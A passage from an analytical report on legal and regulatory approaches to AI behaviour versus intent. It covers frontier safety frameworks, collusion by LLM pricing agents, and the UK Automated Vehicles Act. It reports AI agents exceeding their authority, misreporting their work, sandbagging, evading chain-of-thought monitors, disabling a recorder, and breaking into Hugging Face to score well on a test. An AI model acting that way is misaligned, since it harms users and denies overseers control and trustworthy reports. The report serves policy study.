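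xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, seems to have dropped the earlier numerical limit. It lists "a propensity for deceiving the user" among the behaviours it tracks, and xAI trains its models against deception, but the passages on loss of control name no test and set no maximum rate. They refer to "a set of benchmarks", which xAI reviews regularly and may replace. Being able to change the benchmarks is useful because a fixed test goes out of date, but it also leaves outsiders with nothing to compare a result against.

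California's SB 53 may make this vagueness more attractive. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) is presented as complying with that law. If a company must follow whatever it publishes, a vague limit carries less risk of breaking the law than a precise one. Any company's lawyers could see this advantage, but there is no evidence that it was xAI's reason.

### Google DeepMind's capability levels

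Google DeepMind began with levels for "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. In practice the levels concerned ability, although Google DeepMind (2025) described them in terms that suggest motive, as warnings for when a model "starts to think deceptively". In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, the company still treated the levels as exploratory and set no explicit conditions for accepting the risk.

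Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced them in April with a level called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches this level if it is so good at discovering details of its own situation and evading basic oversight that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards.

In the earlier example, an investigator could not tell from the log why the agent had stopped the recorder. She can apply DeepMind's level without knowing the reason, by telling the agent to find any monitoring and disable it without setting off an alarm. If it succeeds, it has the ability, whether or not it would have done this without the instruction. The words "cannot rule out" also make doubt a reason for more safeguards.

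Motive matters at the next step, in the form of propensity. Once a model has reached the level, Google DeepMind can accept the remaining risk if safeguards have reduced it enough, taking into account the model's propensities and any past incidents. It can also accept the risk if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. The company may therefore release a model that could escape supervision, without special safeguards against misalignment, if it trusts the model's character and security is adequate. These conditions apply to public release and to risky uses inside the company, but not to further development.

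DeepMind makes that judgement itself. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new version an improvement overall but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### Ability against tendency

An AI agent's ability is easier to verify than its intent. If an agent disables a monitor unnoticed during a test, it has shown that it can. An auditor can repeat the test, and it hardly matters whether the agent knew it was being tested.

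The drawback is that the threshold treats very different models alike. Suppose two agents can both disable a recorder when asked. In 10,000 ordinary jobs, one disables it 500 times without being asked and the other never does. Both reach the same level, so a rule based only on that level would put the same burden on both developers and give neither a reason to make its model better behaved.

A limit on propensity would separate the two agents, but the measured rate depends on the test as well as the model. When Ren and colleagues added a single instruction to be honest and truthful, the honesty score of one small Llama model rose by 12.2%, with no change to its weights. A company could use the same instruction to get under a limit, which would be fair only if the model also had that instruction when people used it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points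 out that a test measures behaviour in the situations its designers chose.

Failed tests of ability are also hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task or may be sandbagging, which means performing worse than it can. A model stealthy enough to be dangerous might also be able to hide its stealth, so a finding that a model is below the level is least reliable for the most dangerous models.

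Testers can sometimes find ability that an earlier test missed without knowing why it was missed. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks. The testers then train it briefly on a few solved examples, too few to teach it much, and it solves 75%, so the first score was too low. The model may have held back on purpose, misunderstood the format or learned to refuse such tasks, but in each case 75% is the score to compare with a capability threshold.

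### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's definition of sandbagging includes intent. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines it as "intentionally underperforming" and lists it, along with undermining safeguards, under "Research Categories", which are risks that OpenAI studies but that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The thresholds that have consequences in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concern abilities, such as those in biology and hacking. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, only the hacking category triggers safeguards against misalignment. If so, a model that was very deceptive but mediocre at hacking would not trigger those safeguards.

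eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun preparing another version of the framework after the attack on Hugging Face. The company has already changed its practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage from training to release, and "safety cases" (structured arguments that a model is safe enough). OpenAI also wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment", it trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. These precautions work the same way whether a model means harm or has only misunderstood its task.

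Anthropic's approach has also started from a model's abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy among twelve company policies and identifies capability thresholds as one of their common elements. Under that version, which has since been replaced, if a model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that identified the risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. Those risks would include sabotage of the company's own research. Because Anthropic had to argue that the model was safe, it could not treat a lack of evidence about the model's goals as evidence that the model was safe.

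Sabotage is mostly a danger inside the company developing the models, where they write code and help train their successors, so a condition on public release does nothing to prevent it. Exame, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic recently delayed a stage of training to strengthen its safety measures, and that the company accepts that keeping a model in-house does not remove the risk.

### The EU code of practice

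The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's framework might look like if it drew mainly on that chapter. xAI takes its four main risks from the same chapter: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", so the definition does not depend on what the model intended.

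The chapter distinguishes between a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its affordances (the tools and access it has). The propensities it lists include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to make things up, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and collusion with other models. A developer can treat each propensity as a frequency, such as how often a model in a given situation acts to prevent a change to its goals, even though some of them sound like motives. The list covers what developers should consider when they assess a risk, but it sets no maximum rate for any item.

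One item, "lawlessness", is closer to an objective standard. It means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in a similar position would have. An investigator could apply this standard to the agents that attacked Hugging Face without determining their motive, because a reasonable person in their position would not have broken into another company to do well on a test.

Whether an incident counts as serious depends on its results, such as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The attack on Hugging Face could qualify if the breach was serious enough, without anyone having to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI.

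A model that falsifies its logs but harms nobody would probably not cause a serious incident in this sense, although California wrote its deception category for that case. OpenAI has tried to fill part of the gap voluntarily. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. OpenAI's staff can testify to whether behaviour was unexpected, because that depends on what they expected.

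### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and could use outside tools or services even when this was unsafe. The tests also found that it was less accurate than its predecessor in reporting what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI described this inaccurate reporting as deceptive behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke more plainly of how the model "communicates back to the user" about its work.

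OpenAI can identify both problems without determining the model's motive. If a user asks an agent to draft an email and it sends the email, it has exceeded its authority, whatever the reason. If it then reports that the email is still a draft, the log contradicts the report. OpenAI would have the same grounds for holding the model back whether it called the false report deception, carelessness or a bug.

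The press accounts give no rates for either problem, do not describe the tests in detail, and do not state the threshold OpenAI applied. If the earlier model misreported 1% of its jobs, "higher levels" of deception could mean 2% or 20%. It is also unclear how OpenAI weighed these problems against the model's strengths. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at avoiding what the company calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle will seldom exceed its authority, so its rate of overstepping is hard to interpret without its rate of task completion.

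OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause and to use training that rewards the right behaviour. That training could make a model's reports more accurate, or teach it to misreport only in situations the tests don't cover.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes from the model's system card, OpenAI's account of its safety tests. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, which makes the reassuring scores harder to trust. It met OpenAI's highest threshold for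 hacking ability, and OpenAI released it with added safeguards.

So OpenAI shelved one model because of how it tended to behave, and released a later one that had crossed its highest capability threshold. These decisions may have been right, since failing to mention an obstacle can be less serious than making a false claim, and the later model may have been much better at staying within its instructions. But outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI applied the same standard both times without knowing how often each model misbehaved and what rate OpenAI would accept.

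Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI also had reasons to release something soon. GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI says that an internal advisory group may review such decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. A regulator that also wanted to review them could start by requesting the test instructions, the number of runs and the pass mark. OpenAI could provide all three without first working out what its model intended.

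## Pricing programs and the requirement of an agreement

Two petrol stations face each other across a main road. If their owners meet and agree to charge $5 a gallon, they have formed a cartel. If instead each owner stops cutting prices because the other matches every cut within the hour, drivers may pay the same $5 even though neither owner has broken the law.

Under cartel law, the difference between these cases is whether the firms agreed. US courts have described an agreement as a "meeting of minds". In the European Union, Article 101 of the main treaty covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Under both systems, a firm may watch its competitors and respond to them independently. The mental element is what the firms understood between them, not only what one of them wanted. An owner who wants high prices and gets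 them without anyone's cooperation has not broken cartel law.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that US courts prefer evidence of open coordination because they cannot read sellers' minds. Courts sometimes found a conspiracy without explicit communication in the 1930s and 1940s, but in 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, had given a practical reason for not prohibiting it. He thought parallel pricing was undesirable, but did not see how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting prices.

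Courts can still infer an agreement from parallel prices plus other evidence that makes independent action unlikely. For example, the stations' owners might have had dinner together the night before they raised prices, and the rise would have ruined either owner if the other had not followed.

### Programs that learn to charge high prices

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists published simulations of sellers setting prices without anyone meeting to discuss them. Each seller used a Q-learning program, which estimates the long-run profit from each price and revises its estimates after every round. Each program was instructed only to maximise its own seller's profit. The programs learned to charge more than competing sellers would. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually raised their prices again over several rounds.

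The station owners behave this way in the lawful version of the story. If two human sellers can legally do this, it is hard to see how two programs could break the law by doing the same thing.

Other researchers doubted that the simulations showed a real danger. Hartline and colleagues quote a 2022 re-examination that found insufficient evidence that such programs "systematically learn collusive strategies". Abada and Lambin showed that similar prices can arise because programs explore too little and so never discover that a lower price would earn more. The programs also needed long training, and competitors could exploit them. In real markets, however, a study of German petrol stations found that prices rose substantially after both stations in a local pair switched from manual to algorithmic pricing, though it does not show what the programs had learned.

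Pricing programs built on language models do not need long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two simulated firms its own GPT-4 agent and had the firms compete for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had left for itself. Fish and colleagues did not tell the agents how demand worked or that the competitor was a program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

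The researchers compared two sets of instructions that both made long-run profit the top priority. The "profit" wording also included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability. In the "undercutting" wording, a statement that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more replaced that warning.

In this market, a unit costs 1 to supply. Based on the experiment's demand formula, two competing firms would each charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. Each wording was tested in 21 runs, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The profit wording led to much higher prices, and under it the two firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues got similar results when demand varied at random and when the firms used different wordings. They got similar results again in 2026, when they repeated the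 experiment with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

Neither wording mentions cooperation, retaliation or price wars. A regulator policing the instructions firms give their pricing agents would have to know that a reminder to protect profits is the riskier of the two, and few people would guess this from reading them.

### What the written plans prove

The agents wrote down their plans in every round. Of 88,419 sentences in these plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to points in the finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038.

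This is better evidence than the plans alone, since a chain of thought can leave out what caused a decision. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, so the new sentence was not the only change. But erasing them can hardly explain why prices rose after one kind of sentence and fell after the other.

The prices show a similar pattern. Agents given the profit wording charged about 10 cents more for every extra dollar their competitor had charged in the previous round, compared with about 2 cents for agents given the undercutting wording. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

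Suppose a court accepts all of this and finds that each agent kept its price up because it feared retaliation. The station owner has the same fear, and the law allows him to act on it. Even someone who could read both agents' intentions perfectly could find two separate intentions and no understanding between them. Better lie detectors or probes would therefore not close this gap in the law, although they might settle whether an agent had deceived its developer.

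The firms' own intentions would not help a prosecutor much either. A shopkeeper worried about the law might ask the model whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this in October 2024, the answer was no. Two shopkeepers could both get this answer, believe it, and still end up with prices close to a monopolist's.

The case is different if the programs can communicate. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models had other means of communication and used them to collude. A court could then read the messages, but would have to decide whether two programs can make an agreement on behalf of their owners. US law already accepts that "electronic agents" can conclude contracts, so attributing an agreement to the owners may be easier than attributing a program's criminal intent to a company.

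### An audit that ignores motive

Hartline and colleagues propose checking each seller's prices instead of looking for an agreement. A station that charges $5 when it would earn more at $4.50, given the price at the station opposite, is giving up profit. An independent seller has little reason to do this repeatedly, but a member of a cartel does.

The audit measures the money passed up, which is called calibrated regret. For one seller, it is

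$$R=\max_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\big(\sigma(p^t)-c\big)\,x^t\big(\sigma(p^t)\big)-\big(p^t-c\big)\,x^t\big(p^t\big)\Big]$$

where:

- $T$ is the number of rounds, and $t$ is the number of a particular round;
- $p^t$ is the price that the seller charged in round $t$;
- $c$ is what it costs the seller to supply one unit;
- $x^t(p)$ is the number of units the seller would have sold in round $t$ at price $p$, with every competitor's price left as it was;
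- $\sigma$ is a replacement rule, which assigns to each price on the seller's list either another price from the list or the same one;
- $\max$ means that the auditor uses whichever rule would have earned the seller most.

The first product in the brackets is the profit the seller would have made in that round under the rule, and the second is the profit it actually made. Regret cannot be negative, because one possible rule leaves every price unchanged.

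Suppose a stall sells umbrellas, which cost it $4 each, for either $6 or $10. A stall on the next corner sells them too.

| Round | Price charged | Sales at $6 | Sales at $10 | Profit at $6 | Profit at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 40 | 10 | $80 | $60 |
| 2 | $6 | 25 | 3 | $50 | $18 |
| 3 | $10 | 45 | 12 | $90 | $72 |
| 4 | $10 | 35 | 13 | $70 | $78 |

The stall made $210 in the three rounds when it charged $10. It would have made $240 at $6, which is $30 more. In round 2, replacing $6 with $10 would have lost it $32. The best rule therefore replaces $10 with $6 and keeps $6 where the stall already charged it, so the stall's regret is $30 over four rounds, or $7.50 a round. The stall was right to charge $10 in round 4, but a rule has to make the same change in every round with the same price. This restriction keeps the auditor from blaming a seller for failing to predict each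 day's customers.

The auditor considers each price separately because some sellers know more than others. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller can recognise customers who will not pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while its competitor charges everyone 0.66. No single price would have earned this seller more, so it would pass a test that only compared its profits with those from a fixed price. But the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret includes that missed profit.

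#### The data and what passing shows

Half of the sales figures in the umbrella table are for prices that the stall did not charge. To estimate them, an auditor needs a log of each price charged, the sales at that price, and the probability that the program would choose it at the time. Suppose the program has a 1 in 10 chance of charging $6 in each round. If it charges $6 and sells 40 umbrellas, the auditor divides 40 by 1/10 and records 400 sales at $6 for that round. For rounds at any other price, the auditor records zero sales at $6. Over many rounds, the average of these records will be close to the average sales the stall would have made if it had always charged $6.

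This audit works only if the program occasionally tries every price. Hartline and colleagues show that developers can add such trials to any good pricing program at little cost. The auditor doesn't need the program's source code or the competitors' records, but does need to know a range that contains the seller's costs.

The audit also needs many rounds. Suppose there are only two prices, the program tries each at least a tenth of the time, and the auditor wants to distinguish a regret of 5% of the higher price from one twice as large. For 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives about 2 million rounds. A large online marketplace could run that many, but a small seller such as an umbrella stall could not.

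A seller that passes the test has shown only that its prices were close to the most profitable response to the market for some believable cost. Hartline and colleagues call this "plausible non-collusion". A seller that fails may have colluded or used a bad pricing program. They argue that regulators could require every seller to pass anyway, because good programs are easy to obtain and a firm that wants profit has no legitimate use for a bad one.

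A later paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), considers a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program or an honest one. If the coin picks the honest program, the seller passes the audit, even if the auditor knows about the coin. A criminal lawyer might well think this seller had a guilty mind. But the audit covers only what happened in the run, and the paper argues that no test based on observable data could do more.

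The audit also avoids Breyer's difficulty, which is that a court can hardly order the owner of a petrol station to ignore how the station opposite will react. A regulator can order a firm to use a program with low regret, and the formula for regret leaves out competitors' reactions because it holds their prices fixed.

#### Unknown costs

Auditors often don't know exactly what a seller's goods cost. If each umbrella had cost the stall $5 instead of $4, it would have made $175 in the three rounds when it charged $10, compared with $120 if it had charged $6 in those rounds, so its regret would be zero. Hartline and colleagues resolve this uncertainty in the seller's favor, so the stall passes if $5 is a believable cost.

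The 2025 paper shows that this can let real overcharging pass the audit. In its simulations, two Q-learning programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, although the highest competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's true cost was 0.1. At that cost, the audit estimated the seller's regret at about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. If the auditor also had to accept 0.3 as a possible cost, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed.

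Hartline and colleagues' refinement no longer requires a program to try every price, but it is stricter about missing sales figures than about costs. If the program had no chance of charging a price, the auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price the program might have charged, or the maximum possible if there was no lower one. This assumption is the least favourable to the seller, so a seller cannot pass the audit by hiding what it might have earned.

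The refinement offers no formula for costs. It recommends that the regulator investigate which costs are reasonable in that market, and suggests that software suppliers could be required to log the cost each seller enters. Investigating costs makes the audit slower and more open to argument. But invoices and payroll records document costs, so they are easier to investigate than a program's reasons.

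### High prices without threats

A narrower behavioural rule would ban programs that punish competitors for cutting prices. Many economists consider the threat of such punishment essential to collusion. They would attribute other cases of high prices to someone's failure to maximise profit.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high without threats. In a simplified example, Al and Bea each offer the same item, which costs them nothing, to one customer per round. They charge whole dollars up to $10, and whoever is cheaper makes the sale. Bea's program charges $5 or $10 with equal probability, regardless of what Al does.

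Al's program learns from experience to charge $9. At $4 it would make every sale and earn $4 a round. At $9 it sells only when Bea charges $10, which is half the rounds, but it averages $4.50. Bea sells in the other rounds and averages $2.50. The customer pays $7 on average, although ordinary competition would have brought the price down to $1 or $2.

Al would pass the audit, because $9 is his best response to Bea. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that something similar happens whenever the first seller's program reliably keeps regret low, including when it is the kind of program that Hartline and colleagues want sellers to use. If the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a substantial share of what a monopolist would earn. Numerical evidence suggests that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level.

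This is a strong argument against a rule that bans only threats, since Bea's program cannot threaten anyone. It is weaker against the regret audit, because Bea would fail. With Al at $9, she could have charged $8 every time and earned $8 a round, so her regret is $5.50. Hartline and colleagues make this reply in the 2025 paper, and add that two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while charging more than competitive prices. The audit therefore has to cover every important seller. If it covered only Al, he would pass while customers went on paying $7.

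Bea might complain that the $8 a round was never available to her. If she had charged $8, Al's program would soon have learned to charge $7, and the two would have undercut each other until neither earned much. Her odd pricing is sensible given how his program learns.

Hartline, Long and Zhang had already proposed a standard that covers this kind of case. They count a seller as competing only if it sets the most profitable price given others' current prices. If it gives up profit now because of how others will react later, they call that collusion. Someone who thinks firms are entitled to plan ahead will find this too strict, and US courts have allowed human sellers to set prices this way for decades.

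"Collusion" is also a strange word for what Bea did, since she neither dealt with Al nor paid attention to him. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Hartline argued in 2026 that some high prices are better understood as one seller's failure to compete. That description seems better, and a regulator could act on it without accusing anyone of joining a cartel.

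### Shared software in California and New York

Competitors can also coordinate by using the same software. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential information and align their rents. A rule against such sharing can use structural criteria, such as who uses the program and whose data goes into it. Investigators can check both from contracts and data feeds, even if nobody understands how the program reaches its recommendations.

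California seemed to be moving towards a rule of this kind with AB 325, which took effect in January 2026. Early drafts would have banned pricing programs that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), but legislators dropped that ban. Another draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, prohibited distributing a shared pricing program with the intent that people use it to set prices for similar products. It also covered users who knew or should have known certain facts about the program. "Should have known" is an objective standard, so it could have applied to a careless firm that had made no agreement.

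The final law's broad definition of a "common pricing algorithm," quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, covers any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. But using or distributing one is unlawful only as part of a "contract, combination in the form of a trust, or conspiracy" that already violates the state's antitrust law. The law therefore adds a structural test but keeps the old requirement of an agreement. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that in practice the law may not reach any conduct that was lawful before.

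The law also prohibits coercing someone to adopt a price that a shared program recommends. This doesn't require a conspiracy, and the wording quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* does not specify a state of mind. A platform could presumably break this rule by threatening to remove sellers who ignore its recommended prices. Coercing someone by accident would be hard, but the evidence would mainly be what the platform threatened to do.

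The bigger change may be to what plaintiffs must allege at the start of a case. In federal court, a plaintiff claiming an antitrust conspiracy generally has to allege facts that exclude the possibility of independent action. Under AB 325, a complaint in California only has to make an agreement plausible. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Smith, summarizes the result as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". More plaintiffs should now get to see a firm's documents, where any evidence of an agreement would be, but they must eventually prove the same things as before.

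New York's statute covers only residential rents, but within that market it goes further. It treats landlords as colluding if they knowingly or with reckless disregard set rents using software that performs a coordinating function. A tenant's lawyer still has to prove the landlord's state of mind, but can do so with licence agreements, sales presentations and emails, and does not have to show that one landlord reached an understanding with another.

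Neither statute was written mainly for programs that learn separately to keep prices high. Suppose two Californian shopkeepers each use their own GPT-4 agent, as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. A plaintiff could argue that GPT-4 is a common pricing algorithm, because both shops use it and each agent reads the other shop's prices. The shopkeepers would reply that their agents are proprietary tools, which Paul, Weiss notes remain unaffected. Even if the plaintiff won that argument, he would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. If the case got far enough for him to see the agents' written plans, he would probably find separate concerns about a price war rather than an agreement.

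## Self-driving cars and the replacement of the driver's state of mind

A driver who runs a red light in Britain commits an offence even if she never saw the light. Parliament removed most questions about the driver's mind from traffic law long before cars could drive themselves. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. It is dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would have been obvious to such a driver. Both tests are largely objective, although a court can consider what the driver knew, for example that the brakes were failing.

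Some offences still depend on a state of mind. A driver who fails to stop after an accident has a defence if he can show he didn't know about it. A driver who runs over and kills someone is guilty of murder only if he meant to kill or seriously injure them.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, whether a self-driving car broke the law in Great Britain does not depend on the driver's state of mind. The Act makes a named company answerable for how the car drives.

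### How the Act works

The transport secretary must authorise a car before it can legally drive itself. To pass the Act's self-driving test, the car must have a feature designed "with the intention" that it can travel with nobody controlling or watching it, and must be able to do so "safely and legally". The test refers to the designers' intention, not the car's. A car travels legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This limits the car's propensity to commit infractions, so a single infraction doesn't mean it fails the test. Each authorisation covers only stated locations and circumstances. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), give the example of motorways in daylight.

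The transport secretary must consider a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a car is safe enough. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Its ten principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws and responding to hazards in good time. The draft mentions a car's "intention" only where it covers the need to signal clearly to other road users.

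Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", in practice a company, with a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to ensure the car continues to meet the test. If nobody in the car can take over, as in a driverless shuttle, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey.

A person who could take over but isn't driving is the "user-in-charge". Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven" while the self-driving feature is on. One reason given in the explanatory notes is that many driving offences are strict liability, so she could otherwise be guilty of something the car did. She is still responsible for being sober, for paying tolls and for where she leaves the car.

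Under the Act's central rule, a car commits an infraction if it "does anything that would, were an individual in control of it", be an offence or lead to a penalty charge. For offences, the Act also assumes that "nothing can be proved about the mental state of the notional individual". This assumption seems to have opposite effects, ruling out some offences and removing some defences, although the explanatory notes call it self-explanatory. If a car drives at a pedestrian and kills him, it has probably driven dangerously but has not committed murder, because nobody can prove that the imagined driver wanted to kill. If a car scrapes a cyclist and carries on, the usual defence for failing to stop is unavailable, because it requires proof that the driver was unaware of the collision.

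The government can require companies to share data and to nominate a person responsible for the information they provide. It can also demand documents and interviews to find out "whether, how or why" a car committed an infraction.

Separate inspectors investigate what caused an incident. Under Part 3 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, it is "no part of" their purpose "to establish blame or liability". The Department for Transport describes the investigations as independent. The inspectors are independent of the companies, but they are civil servants appointed by the transport secretary, so an inspector might have to report that the minister who appointed them should not have authorised a car.

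### What was in force in December 2026

The authorisation scheme was not yet operating. The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September, and full implementation should follow in the second half of 2027, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. The Department for Transport still had to analyse the responses in October, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. Parliament does not appear to have approved a final version by December.

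The marketing rules will start earlier. Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) reports that from 7 January 2027 it will be an offence to advertise a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has authorised the car. The government may not have authorised any cars by then.

### A red light

Suppose the scheme is in force and Priya's car has an authorised feature for city streets. She turns it on and reads a novel. The car crosses a junction four seconds after the light turns red, and a cyclist swerves, falls and breaks his wrist.

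An investigator would first check whether the feature was on. The authorisation must specify how to turn it on and off, so the car's log should show this. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that who or what was in control will be fundamental to claims, which is why insurers want access to the data.

If the feature was on, the investigator would then ask whether a human driver would have committed an offence. One would have, so the car committed an infraction. The government can order the company to prevent a repeat, compensate the cyclist or pay a penalty, and it can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. The sections that create these powers contain no defence of reasonable care, though the government can choose not to use the powers. The cyclist can also seek compensation without a government order, because insurers will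 meet civil claims under a 2018 law, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide for the car industry.

Priya has committed no offence. If prosecutors charged her, she would have to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no request to take over had expired. Once a request expires, she is generally liable as the driver, even if she was too absorbed in her novel to notice the request. If the car had handed back control a moment before the junction, she would still be immune unless her own driving fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

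| Question | Does it affect liability for the red light? | Who might still want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car detect the light? | No | Inspectors looking for the cause |
| Did it cross in order to save time? | No | Engineers who have to prevent a repeat |
| Did Priya see the light? | No | Probably nobody |
| Did the company know that its cars sometimes did this? | No | The government, if the company had reported otherwise |

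A self-driving car might run a red light because low sun hid the light from its cameras, or because it had learned that crossing late shortens journeys. Ward and colleagues' definition of intent could distinguish these cases, because only in the second would stopping have been just as good if the car were guaranteed to arrive on time. Both are the same infraction under the Act, so the government can impose a penalty before anyone knows which occurred. The engineers still need to find out, since a better camera won't help a car that has learned to ignore red lights.

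### False safety information

State of mind still matters when people mislead the government. For example, the company might report, as the government requires, that its cars miss one red light in a million when the true figure is one in 10,000.

The company commits an offence even if the wrong figure came from a spreadsheet error that nobody noticed, unless it can prove that it "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence". The individual it nominated is also guilty unless he can prove the same about himself.

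If an engineer deleted the failed tests, prosecutors could charge him personally, but would have to prove he acted "with the intention of preventing the provision of accurate information". A senior manager is guilty of the company's offence only if he "consents to or connives in" it. An employee whom the government summons for interview commits an offence if he knowingly or recklessly gives a false answer that matters.

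The maximum sentence for giving false safety information is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the truth would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. With penalties this severe, it makes sense to consider what people knew and intended.

The car's records could also be false. Suppose its software logged a red light as green and the company passed the log to the government. The company would have supplied false information, whether the software misread the light or had learned to hide its mistakes. To avoid conviction, it would have to prove that it had taken proper care to check its logs. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer's duty to report such a log would depend partly on what the model was trying to do.

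### Applying the model to AI agents

The false log is a good reason to copy parts of the Act for general-purpose AI agents, and the parts described here don't depend on anything specific to driving. If developers had to give a regulator accurate logs, a developer that passed on faked entries would be responsible for them, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent had meant to trick a scorer or a person. Requiring a named entity would settle in advance whether the developer or the deployer is responsible. Inspectors with legal powers would also be in a stronger position than METR and Redwood were at OpenAI, where they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards.

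Some also support comparing an agent with an imagined person. Ayres and Balkin want to hold the people behind AI agents to objective standards, and the EU code's definition of lawlessness applies an objective standard to the models themselves.
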